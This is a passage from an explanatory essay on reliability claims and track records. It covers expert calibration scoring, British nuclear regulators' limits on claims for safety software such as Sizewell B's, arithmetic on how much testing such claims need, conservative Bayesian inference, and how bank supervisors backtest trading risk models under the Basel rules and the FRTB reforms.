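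The experts usually give a low, a middle and a high value. They think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will lie between the low and high values. The analyst calculates each expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have done at least as badly, and multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

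For example, suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. All ten true values fall inside the first expert's ranges, with five above the middle value and five below. Only four fall inside the second expert's ranges, two on each side of the middle value, while three fall above the ranges and three below. The calibration scores are about 0.55 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second. Even if the second expert's ranges were much narrower, that could hardly make up for a difference of 300 to 1.

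*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights for every expert, using 33 studies that had applied Cooke's method between 2006 and 2015. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions that had set Cooke's weights, which favors them. In a harder test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights had the better combined score in 26 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

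On the questions held back, Cooke's weights had a better combined score than equal weights because their ranges were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Seed questions therefore helped to find experts who gave useful answers, but the lower calibration score matters for anyone setting a confidence cap. The researchers had to test on other seed questions because the true values of the quantities the experts were hired to estimate rarely become known.

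The refund shop can use closed requests as seed questions, such as 60 electronics returns from a supplier's files where the right decision is now clear. If they are a fair sample of what the shop will receive, they count as ordinary outcomes, and 59 clean results support a lower bound of 0.95 before the software handles any live requests. They are weaker evidence if the supplier kept only the easy cases, and no evidence if the software saw the same files in training. If the shop can't tell how well the files match its own customers, it can treat them as one more product line and shrink its estimate towards their results, then collect its own outcomes in shadow mode.

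## Britain's limits on claims for nuclear safety software

British regulators limit how reliable anyone may claim a nuclear reactor's shutdown software to be, because nobody can build its calibration record from real emergencies before the reactor starts. The refund shop sees new outcomes every day and loses $40 on a mistake, but shutdown software may go for years without a real emergency, and a failure could release radioactive material.

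A reactor protection system monitors signals such as coolant temperature. When a signal passes its limit, the system drops control rods into the core and starts the pumps that cool the fuel. Engineers use the term "demand" for each occasion when the system has to act, and they state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. A claim of 1 in 1,000 amounts to 99.9% confidence that the system will work on the next demand.

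How reliable a protection system must be depends on how often the faults it guards against occur. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* illustrates this with round numbers. Many regulators want fewer than one release of radioactivity in a million years, and some faults, such as losing the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against those faults must fail less than once in 10 million demands.

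### The claim for Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. Its computer-based primary protection system runs the same software, about 100,000 lines of code, on four channels. If a component breaks in one channel, the others carry on, but the extra channels do little to protect against a software mistake because it is present in all four.

British nuclear engineers already had a rule not to claim a chance of failure below 1 in 100,000 for systems that rely on identical copies. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a report by the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, describes how a stricter limit for software followed. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, decided that 1 in 10,000 was about the best anyone could claim for software. It thought 1 in 100,000 was impracticable to demonstrate with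 the techniques of the time.

Developers could claim even 1 in 10,000 only for software that passed a "special case procedure". *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains this procedure from the regulator's side. The developer had to follow accepted standards and trace each design feature back to a requirement. Independent assessors then had to examine and test the finished product.

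The Sizewell B safety case, the written argument that the plant was safe enough, relied on the computer system having a probability of failure no higher than 1 in 1,000. The study group favours a modest claim because falling short of the procedure in any way weakens the case for 1 in 10,000, and because the evidence should support more reliability than the plant needs, to leave a margin for error.

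Assessors reviewed the documents and code, analysed the program mathematically, and checked that the code installed in the computers matched the code they had reviewed. They also used a test harness to feed the system randomly chosen sequences of plant signals. Rolls-Royce and Associates developed the harness, according to Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*. Welbourne puts the total effort at 250 person-years.

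*Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports an open letter in which the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. The society suggested upgrading the plant's secondary protection system, which contains no computers. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the company building the plant, answered that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament, shows that the inspectorate replied that it was already dealing with the issues in the letter, and that Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the primary system.

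### How many tests a claim needs

The refund shop's zero-error bound also shows how many tests a reliability claim needs, here at 99% confidence instead of 95%. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough clean, independent tests to bring 0.999ⁿ down to 0.01:

*n* = ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600.

Claiming a probability of failure ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The times in the table assume about five minutes per test, as with the Sizewell B test harness.

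| Claimed failure probability | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time at five minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 438 years |

Testing could therefore support the figure for Sizewell B and, if it continued for a long time, the 1991 limit, but not the 1 in 10 million that the plant needed.

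The same arithmetic applies to the Darlington plant in Canada, where Welbourne reports about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. That many tests without a failure support a claim, at 99% confidence, of no more than about 1 failure in 2,200 demands. Welbourne understood the claim for each of Darlington's two computer systems to be about 1 in 10,000, so the remaining evidence had to come from analysis of the design and code.

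The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Testers must draw them at random, in proportion to how often each kind of emergency would occur, and return the system to the same state before every test. They must also judge each result correctly, because a test harness that overlooks one kind of failure will report none of that kind, however often it occurs.

### How a simpler system carries the remaining risk

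With the computer system alone, ten demands a year and a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would mean one unprotected fault every 100 years. Sizewell B's secondary system is hard-wired, with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which brings the figure down to one unprotected fault in a million years.

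The backup doesn't have to cover every fault. A minister told Parliament that the computer system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, a primary system that fails once in 1,000 demands limits unprotected events to one in 10 million years, even without a backup.

Independence matters as much as the two figures. If the secondary system failed on 1% of the demands that the primary also failed on, instead of 0.01%, the joint failure probability would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the target. The secondary system might still meet its own claim of 1 in 10,000 over all demands.

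A second computer system is a doubtful backup for the first because some demands are harder than others, and programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. If 1% of demands are hard, and two programs each fail independently on 10% of those and never on the rest, each program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. Both fail together on 1% of the hard demands, or 1 in 10,000 overall, not the 1 in a million that comes from multiplying their overall failure probabilities. The second program therefore improves reliability only tenfold in this example. The Advisory Committee's study group gives a similar rule of thumb, that separately written software improves reliability by little more than tenfold.

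A hard-wired system of a few simple circuits is different because engineers may be able to rule out whole classes of design fault. In its more recent assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor design, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also accepted a hardware-based secondary system as adequately different from the computer-based protection.

### The limits today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now regulates Britain's nuclear sites. Its inspectors use *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which starts from a failure probability of about 0.3 for any computer-based system. In the refund shop's terms, this caps confidence at 70%. ONR chose 0.3 so that anyone claiming even 0.1 would clearly have to justify it.

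The justification has two parts. The developer must demonstrate "production excellence", meaning sound methods and thorough testing from the first specification onwards. A separate team must then examine the finished system, preferably using different methods from the developer's. If that team finds many faults, the operator must have them corrected, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

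How far the claim can go depends on the system's safety class.

| Safety class | Usual claim | Best claim, with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the most important | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR also tells inspectors to allow a claim of no better than about 1 in 10 for several low-grade control systems combined, unless the operator justifies them to the standard for safety systems. This limit stops operators from claiming a little risk reduction for each system and multiplying the claims together.

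Where a plant needs a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could cause a large radioactive release, ONR expects a simple hardware backup. It will consider using two different computer systems instead as a special case, but regards the independence of such systems as an open question despite years of research.

### Why a long clean run promises so little

A reactor protection system acts on demand, while flight controls and other systems that run continuously build up hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) works out how much evidence of reliability those hours provide.

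Suppose software fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer who knows almost nothing can begin by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the survival chance over that density gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

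When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next hour is 99.9%, and the next 10,000 hours about 9%. This is Laplace's rule applied to hours instead of separate decisions.

Civil aircraft regulators commonly require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer who began knowing almost nothing about the software would have to see it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure to conclude that it had only a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

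An observer who starts with more confidence needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that initial confidence. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, someone who gives the software an even chance of running for *b* hours without failure will, after a test of *t*₀ hours with no failures, give it an even chance of running for another *b* + *t*₀. To give it an even chance of running for a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have given it an even chance of running for 999,000 before the test.

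Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive *m* miles without a death, where

e^(−1.09*m*/100,000,000) = 0.05,

which gives *m* ≈ 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

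Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only a claim that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. The total also combines different versions of the software, so the current version has a shorter record. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a much shorter record can show whether driverless cars cause fewer of them.

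### Working from a partial belief

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a single claim that an expert makes but cannot be certain of. The calculation uses whichever prior gives the worst answer while still agreeing with that partial belief, an approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The expert does not have to supply a full prior, which would mean putting a probability on every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can do that honestly. The method also avoids assuming total ignorance, which would be odd for software that experts have spent 250 person-years examining.

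Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a protection system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000. Before any testing, it puts the other 10% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101,

or about 1 in 10. Nearly all of it comes from the assessor's doubt.

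Now suppose the system passes 100 tests. A system that always fails would not have passed one, so that prior is no longer the worst. The remaining 10% does most harm at a failure probability bad enough to matter but good enough to have a fair chance of passing, which here is about 1 in 89. A system that bad passes 100 tests 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the better one. Its share of the belief drops from 10% to 3.8%, and the chance of failure on the next demand becomes

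0.962 × 0.001 + 0.038 × 0.0113 = 0.0014,

or about 1 in 720. Laplace's rule would give 1 in 102 for the same tests, so the partial belief has made the estimate about seven times better.

More testing soon stops helping. After 1,000 clean tests the worst-case probability of failure is 1 in 960, and it never falls below 1 in 1,000 because the assessor hasn't ruled out that value. Claiming a lower probability requires a stronger initial belief. An assessor who started out 90% confident that the software had no faults could claim about 1 in 25,000 after the same 1,000 tests. That confidence might be reasonable for a very short program, but it would be hard to defend for one with 100,000 lines.

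### Whether a fixed limit is arbitrary

One objection to a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is that it treats excellent software and merely good software alike. Littlewood and Strigini, whose work others cite in support of such ceilings, agree. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they point out that their earlier paper set no numerical limit, although readers often attribute one to it. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, since a reactor protection program can in principle be a few lines long while air traffic control runs on vast networks of software.

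A cautious figure for software failure can also mislead, because engineers use a plant's risk model to decide which dangers to reduce first, and most of the model's other inputs are best estimates. Research published by ONR found that analysts lack guidance on making best estimates for software, which they need to keep software failures from artificially dominating the results. If software failures do dominate, an operator could spend money on the software when spending it elsewhere would do more good.

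The British limits do take the quality of a design into account. Good design and independent checking lower the claimed probability of failure from 0.3 to 1 in 10,000, a 3,000-fold improvement. ONR also lets an operator argue for a more favourable best estimate in the risk model, and says that future advances in software engineering could justify a lower limit.

Nobody has an agreed way to turn good practice into a reliability figure. IEC 61508, an international standard, recommends stricter methods for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that even the engineers who rely on the standard had not agreed what reliability those methods achieve. Nor had anyone collected figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. Without such figures, an engineer who claims a 1 in a million chance of failure because the design is good is in much the same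 position as refund software that reports 99% confidence with no track record.

The ceiling is also close to what testing could support at Sizewell B, where 46,000 tests would have taken 160 days and ten times as many would have taken more than four years. Faster computers have weakened that argument, because engineers can now run far more tests on simulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that doubts about the test equipment then become the main limit. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the equipment overlooks a fault affecting 5% of demands, that alone adds 1 in 20,000 to the failure probability, which is half of what the ceiling allows. Running more tests on the same equipment won't reduce it.

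The exact figure of 1 in 10,000 is still a judgement, and it may well be too strict for a very short program. The strict limit was workable at Sizewell B because a set of hard-wired circuits could do the same job for the more common faults. Where no simple backup exists, an operator under such a limit must either run the system at a higher acknowledged risk or not run it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that society should make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk.

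## Bank risk models that lose permission when their forecasts fail

A bank finds out every evening whether it lost more money than its risk model forecast, whereas a reactor's shutdown software may run for years without a real emergency. Bank regulators can therefore use a model's record to decide how far to trust it, and can withdraw permission to use it when the record is bad.

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies have to fund part of those holdings with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital they need, and national regulators write those standards into their own rules. A bank can calculate the amount with the regulators' standard formula or with its own risk model, which can take more account of how its holdings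 offset one another and often gives a smaller figure. A bank saves money when its model understates the risk, so it needs a supervisor's approval to use one.

### A forecast for every trading day

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only 1% of days, an average of 2.5 days in a year of about 250 trading days.

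The model makes a new forecast each day because the bank's holdings change. Backtesting compares the forecasts with the results. When a day's loss is larger than forecast, supervisors call that day an exception. The rules are in the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023.

Backtesting checks calibration at one confidence level, and only for overconfidence. A model that forecast losses far larger than any that occurred would never have an exception, although its bank would have to hold more capital. The count also doesn't reflect how far a loss exceeds the forecast. With a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception.

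The capital calculation chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the 97.5% VaR, as it would be in a period of market stress. Supervisors find this figure hard to backtest because it covers ten days or more, and a trading bank may change many of its holdings in that time. They instead test the one-day VaR from the same model.

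The one-day loss forecast assumes that the bank keeps its closing positions overnight, but traders buy and sell the next day, and a loss on those trades doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Banks therefore calculate both the actual result and a hypothetical one, which is what yesterday's closing positions would have gained or lost at today's prices. They leave fees and commissions out of both, since steady fee income could hide a trading loss. Supervisors count the exceptions for each result separately and use the higher count.

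### Why the Committee refused a single cut-off

If a model is accurate and the days are independent, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is then

(250 choose *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

This gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions, 13.4% of exactly four and 6.7% of exactly five. The chance of five or more is 10.8%, so a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject that share of accurate models.

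A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bad model. Suppose losses stay within the forecast on only 97% of days, so that exceptions happen three times as often as they should. Replacing 0.01 with 0.03 and 0.99 with 0.97 in the formula gives a 37.5% chance of six or fewer exceptions, which is the chance that a supervisor using a cut-off of seven would accept such a model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the chances of both errors for many cut-offs, including these three.

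| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | 98% models accepted | 97% models accepted | 95% models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

The Committee says it divides the results into three zones because no single cut-off keeps both errors low. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where supervisors normally take no action. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the result could come from an accurate model or an inaccurate one. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which an accurate model would reach about once in 4,000 years.

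The amber zone starts at the lowest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Over 250 days that number is five, with a probability of 95.88%. The red zone starts at ten, where the same probability reaches 99.99%. Each year, 10.8% of accurate models, or about one in nine, land in the amber zone. The share is higher than 5% because the 95.88% includes years with exactly five exceptions, which count as amber.

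The evidence against a model also grows quickly within the amber zone. A model with 97% coverage is only 1.6 times as likely as an accurate one to produce five exceptions, but about 15 times as likely to produce seven and more than 100 times as likely to produce nine. A supervisor has good reason to treat five exceptions as grounds for further inquiry and nine as nearly conclusive evidence that the model is inaccurate. Banks have to document and explain every exception, and before a supervisor acts on a result in the amber zone, it should encourage the bank to provide more information.

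### What each exception costs

Each exception from the fifth to the tenth raises the multiplier that the bank applies to its modelled losses.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Days within the forecast | Multiplier | Multiplier implied by a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 98.4% or more | 1.50 | |
| 5 | Amber | 98.0% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 97.6% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
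| 7 | Amber | 97.2% | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 96.8% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 96.4% | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| 10 or more | Red | 96.0% or less | 2.00, or a ban | 1.99 |

A bank with steady modelled losses of $100 million therefore holds $150 million against them in the green zone, $170 million after a fifth exception and $200 million after a tenth. The supervisor can also ban the model in the red zone, and may consider a ban in the amber zone if the model has severe basic faults.

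The Committee wanted each increase to bring the model back to a 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the forecast held on 98% of days. In a normal distribution, losses stay within 2.054 standard deviations 98% of the time and within 2.326 standard deviations 99% of the time. The forecasts therefore need to be about 1.13 times as large (2.326/2.054), which raises the multiplier from 1.50 to about 1.70. The last column repeats this calculation for the other rows.

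This is much like the refund shop subtracting nine points from software that overstates its confidence by nine points. But the correction is weaker than it looks, because the multipliers are almost exactly what a normal distribution gives, and extreme losses are more common than that in real markets. According to the guidance, concern about extreme losses was an important factor in choosing the increases. Yet protection against the extra extreme losses has to come from the basic multiplier of 1.50, which applies even to a model with a perfect record.

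### How little 250 days can prove

If bank supervisors required a lower bound of 99%, as the refund shop requires one of 90%, no model could pass on a year's results, because even 250 days without an exception give a lower bound of only 98.8%. A bank would need 299 days without an exception, and an accurate model has only a 5% chance of producing that result.

Under the Basel Committee's rules, once a bank has approval, supervisors presume that its model is accurate until the exceptions, days when losses exceed the forecast, make that hard to believe. A model with four exceptions stays in the green zone, but that record gives a lower bound of only 96.4% on the share of days when losses stay within the forecast. Losses could therefore be exceeding the forecast 3.6 times as often as they should.

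That would be a poor rule for a shop that had nothing else to rely on. It is easier to defend for banks, because supervisors examine a model before approving it and the 1.50 multiplier leaves a margin for error. Wrongly rejecting a model also does harm, since the bank then has to use a formula that may describe its risks less well.

A longer record would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 19 exceptions would reject fewer than 1% of accurate models and accept fewer than 2% of those with 97% coverage. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank may have changed its model, its traders and most of what it trades. In that case, the oldest results would no longer be relevant to the forecasts supervisors want to check.

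The figures also depend on exceptions being independent from day to day. Large losses tend to cluster when markets are in turmoil, so a bank may have six exceptions in a month and none for the next two years. A model that is accurate over a decade can therefore reach the red zone in a bad year much more often than the binomial formula implies, and a poor model can have few exceptions in a calm year.

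### Permission for one desk at a time

Supervisors approve models separately for each trading desk because a bank-wide total can hide a bad model in one part of the business. A trading desk is a group of traders with a defined strategy, such as dealing in currencies or company bonds.

Each desk calculates its own VaR at 99% and at 97.5%. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months, it can go on trading, but the bank has to use the standard formula instead of the model to set capital for everything the desk holds. This is narrowing by kind of case, because the bank's other desks keep their models.

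The limits are very loose. An accurate desk would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level. Its chance of having more than 12 at the 99% level is about two in a million. A desk with 97% coverage would pass the 99% test 96% of the time, and one with 95% coverage would pass about half the time. But a stricter limit would fail many accurate desks. If five exceptions were enough to fail, a bank with 50 accurate desks would see about five of them fail in an average year.

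Supervisors also use the profit and loss attribution test, a more detailed check that can find faults that exceptions miss. A bank might simplify its bond desk's model by leaving out the difference in yield between company and government bonds. The desk might still have no exceptions in a quiet year, even though that difference is one of its main risks. The test compares the risk model's daily profits and losses with the hypothetical results from the bank's full pricing system over the same 250 days.

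The comparison uses two statistics. A rank correlation shows whether the model's good and bad days match the pricing system's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic shows how far apart the two sets of results are overall. To calculate it, the bank compares the share of days in each set with a result below a given amount, repeats this for every amount, and takes the largest difference. A value of 0.12 means that the largest difference is equivalent to 30 days out of 250.

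A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and loses permission to use its model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is above 0.12. Every other desk is in the amber zone, where it keeps its model but is subject to a capital surcharge.

Regaining permission is harder than keeping it. A desk that has lost permission to use its model must return to the green zone of the attribution test and must also have met the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. A desk with a correlation of 0.75 could therefore keep using its model, but couldn't regain permission if it had already lost it. Because banks repeat the tests quarterly, a desk near the boundary might otherwise gain and lose permission from one quarter to the next.

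When a bank loses permission to use a model, its fallback is already running, as with the hard-wired system at Sizewell B. The full standard, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, requires any bank that uses models to run the standard formula for all its desks too, and to calculate how much capital each approved desk would need on its own. The bank and its supervisor therefore know in advance how much capital a desk would need if its model failed.

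The whole bank also loses the right to use models if less than 10% of its capital requirement for market risk comes from desks that pass the tests.

### When the evidence is missing

A bank has to submit a year of backtesting and attribution results before it can get approval to use a model. This is shadow mode, and it works well for trading because the market provides an outcome every day whether or not anyone acts on the forecast.

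If a bank can't calculate its forecast or its result for a day, that day counts against it as an exception. An accurate model normally has a 10.8% chance of reaching the amber zone, but if the bank loses the data for three days, the chance rises to 71%. The rule is harsh on a bank with a computer fault, but it stops banks from improving their records by failing to produce a number on a bad day, and it gives them a strong reason to keep their systems running.

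A model can also have a full record overall but too little evidence about one of its inputs. These inputs, called risk factors, are market prices and rates such as the dollar–euro exchange rate or the yield on a company's bonds. The exchange rate has a new price every second, but a small company's bonds might trade twice a year. If a bank fills the gaps with estimates, the price history in its model may look reassuringly smooth even though most of the prices didn't come from real trades.

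The price-count test is in chapter MAR31, on model requirements, of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. A risk factor can pass in either of two ways:

- The bank finds at least 24 real prices in a year, with no 90-day period in the past 12 months that has fewer than four.
- The bank finds at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months, however they are spread.

Only one price a day counts. A price is real if it comes from a trade the bank made, a verifiable trade between independent parties, or a quote at which the provider must buy or sell. A bank can use prices from an outside data vendor only if the vendor has its price data audited. Valuations that banks make to settle how much collateral they owe each other don't count.

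Requiring four prices in every 90-day period ensures that the evidence isn't all old. A factor with 24 prices between January and May and none afterwards would fail, but one with 100 prices in the same five months would pass, which seems hard to justify if the concern is whether the market still exists. After a factor passes, the bank must still show that the data it feeds into the model are suitable, though these don't have to be the same prices that it counted.

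Banks have some freedom in how they group prices. A bank could put all bonds that mature within a few years into one group, or split them into several. Finer groups help the model match the pricing system, and so pass the attribution test, but they leave fewer prices in each group. If a bank splits a group of 30 real prices in half, each new group has 15, and both fail because they have too few prices.

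A factor that fails the test is called non-modellable. The desk keeps its model, but the bank must add a separate charge for that factor, based on the loss in a stress scenario. The scenario must be at least as cautious as the model's figure for other risks and assume that the bank needs at least 20 days to exit its position. If the bank can't produce a scenario the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. For $5 million of a small company's bonds, that would be the full $5 million. Using the maximum loss is the banking version of a lower bound of zero, but it applies to one input rather than the whole system.

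If trading falls sharply in many markets at once, many factors could fail the test at every bank. In such extraordinary circumstances, supervisors may keep treating those factors as modellable, but they should not let this lower any bank's capital requirement.

Backtesting doesn't work for some risks. Banks use a separate model for the risk that companies or governments whose bonds they hold will default. It estimates a loss that should be exceeded in only one year out of 1,000, and supporting that estimate at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without such a loss. The Committee accepts that direct validation is impossible and relies on stress tests and other indirect checks, which must go beyond past events. It also sets a minimum default probability of 0.03% a year for every borrower, so no bank may be more than 99.97% sure that a borrower will avoid default that year, however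 strong its record. The Committee does not allow banks to use models for securitised products, such as bundles of mortgages.

### Banks that chose the standard formula

These tests are part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the Committee's overhaul of its rules for trading. Some banks have decided a model isn't worth the effort. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that the Canadian bank BMO and the Swiss bank UBS both chose the standard formula. Both banks also thought regulators might follow the softer rules planned in the United States.

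American regulators published those plans in March 2026. The standard formula would be the default, and banks could use models only for approved desks that passed quarterly tests, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The tests would be easier than Basel's. *Regulators reassessing the FRTB Internal Models Approach*, by LSEG, which sells market data to banks, puts the minimum at 24 real prices a year for factors that banks can trade out of within 20 days, and 16 for others. The attribution test would no longer use rank correlation. Its remaining statistic would not be binding for three years, according to *The Basel endgame* by the software vendor ActiveViam.

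The European Commission considered going much further. *Leaked EU plans offer extra temporary relief for FRTB models* describes a draft from the same month under which two real prices would make a risk factor modellable. The Commission granted temporary relief in June, when it was already planning permanent changes to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

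Most of Britain's new capital rules start in January 2027, but the regulator has delayed the part on internal models by a year to get the calibration right, according to an article by the derivatives trade association ISDA on the news site Mondo Visione. Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that the Bank of England was reviewing the American and European proposals in April before settling its own rules.

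### Whether strict tests discourage banks from building a record

Under the Basel tests, a bank can still build a track record by running a model in shadow mode for as long as it likes and comparing every forecast with what happened in the market. But the tests can reduce the benefit of having that record.

Suppose the standard formula requires $100 million of capital for a desk and a model would require $80 million. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the model saves $2 million a year. Suppose also that the data and staff needed to run the model and pass the tests cost $1.2 million a year. A bank that is sure of keeping permission gains $800,000 a year, after a first year in shadow mode that saves nothing. If the bank expects to lose permission half the time, the average saving falls to $1 million a year, which is less than the model costs. The bank then doesn't build the model, so nobody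 learns how well it would have worked.

A regulator can change that decision by making the tests easier to pass or cheaper to run. It can also raise the capital required under the standard formula, which increases the amount a bank saves by using a model. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the American proposal would raise capital requirements for trading by about 89% if banks used the standard formula for everything, and by about 30% if they kept the models that supervisors have already approved. A bank that now needs $100 million would need about $189 million under the formula and about $130 million with its models. That difference gives banks a strong incentive to use models, provided the models can pass the new tests.

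Regulators want banks to use good models. The Basel Committee says the multiplier increases give banks an incentive to keep their models' forecasts accurate. In its fact sheet on the March proposal, the Federal Reserve (2026) calls the standard formula a "credible fallback" and argues that revised models would make capital requirements respond better to risk. A speaker in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) argues that excessive requirements on low-risk activities have pushed business towards less regulated firms. The speaker was discussing capital rules in general, but the argument also applies to models if the standard formula requires too much capital for a desk whose risks are small and well understood.

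*FRTB models find salvation in US Basel III proposal* reports that risk managers at American banks welcomed the proposal and think its changes to the attribution test and to non-modellable factors make models viable. Wilkes (2026) reports in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* that market-risk experts in Britain thought small differences in the American rules added up to a stronger incentive than their own regulator was offering.

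Banks also have an interest in holding less capital, which is hard to separate from their objections to the tests. When the Commission asked for views on its options, ISDA (2026) found that 14 of 31 banks expected to be worse off under the new rules. Seven of those 14 favoured a multiplier set for each bank, making it their most popular remedy. It would reduce their capital requirements without changing the tests a model has to pass.

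Relief of this kind could even weaken the case for building a record, because a discount on the standard formula reduces the capital a bank saves by using its own model. Wilkes (2026) reported in December, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that the Commission would probably drop such a discount. Banks instead wanted the formula to recognise that gains in one type of asset can offset losses in another. If that change also lowers the requirement, it too will make models less attractive, although a more accurate formula would leave less for a model to improve on.

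Easier tests have not yet brought many models back. Temporary relief in Europe did little to encourage banks to use models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). This is understandable, because a bank has little reason to spend a year building a record for a concession that may soon expire. But even with lasting reforms, risk managers expected only a small rise in the use of models, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The evidence tests are probably not the only obstacle. The Basel rules also limit how far models can reduce a bank's total capital requirement, and that limit would remain even if every desk passed the tests.

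The two ways of softening the tests carry different risks. Accepting two real prices a year would let banks model a risk factor with almost no evidence that anyone trades it, and would give them no reason to look for more. If the attribution test were non-binding for three years, desks would still calculate the results, and supervisors could see how often good models fail before deciding the consequences of failure. In the meantime, some desks would hold too little capital because they used models the test had already shown to be poor. Backtesting would catch the worst of these models, but at Basel's desk limits a model can be wrong five times as often as it should be and still have an even chance of passing.

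## Restrict, study or refuse: how England's health service treats weak evidence

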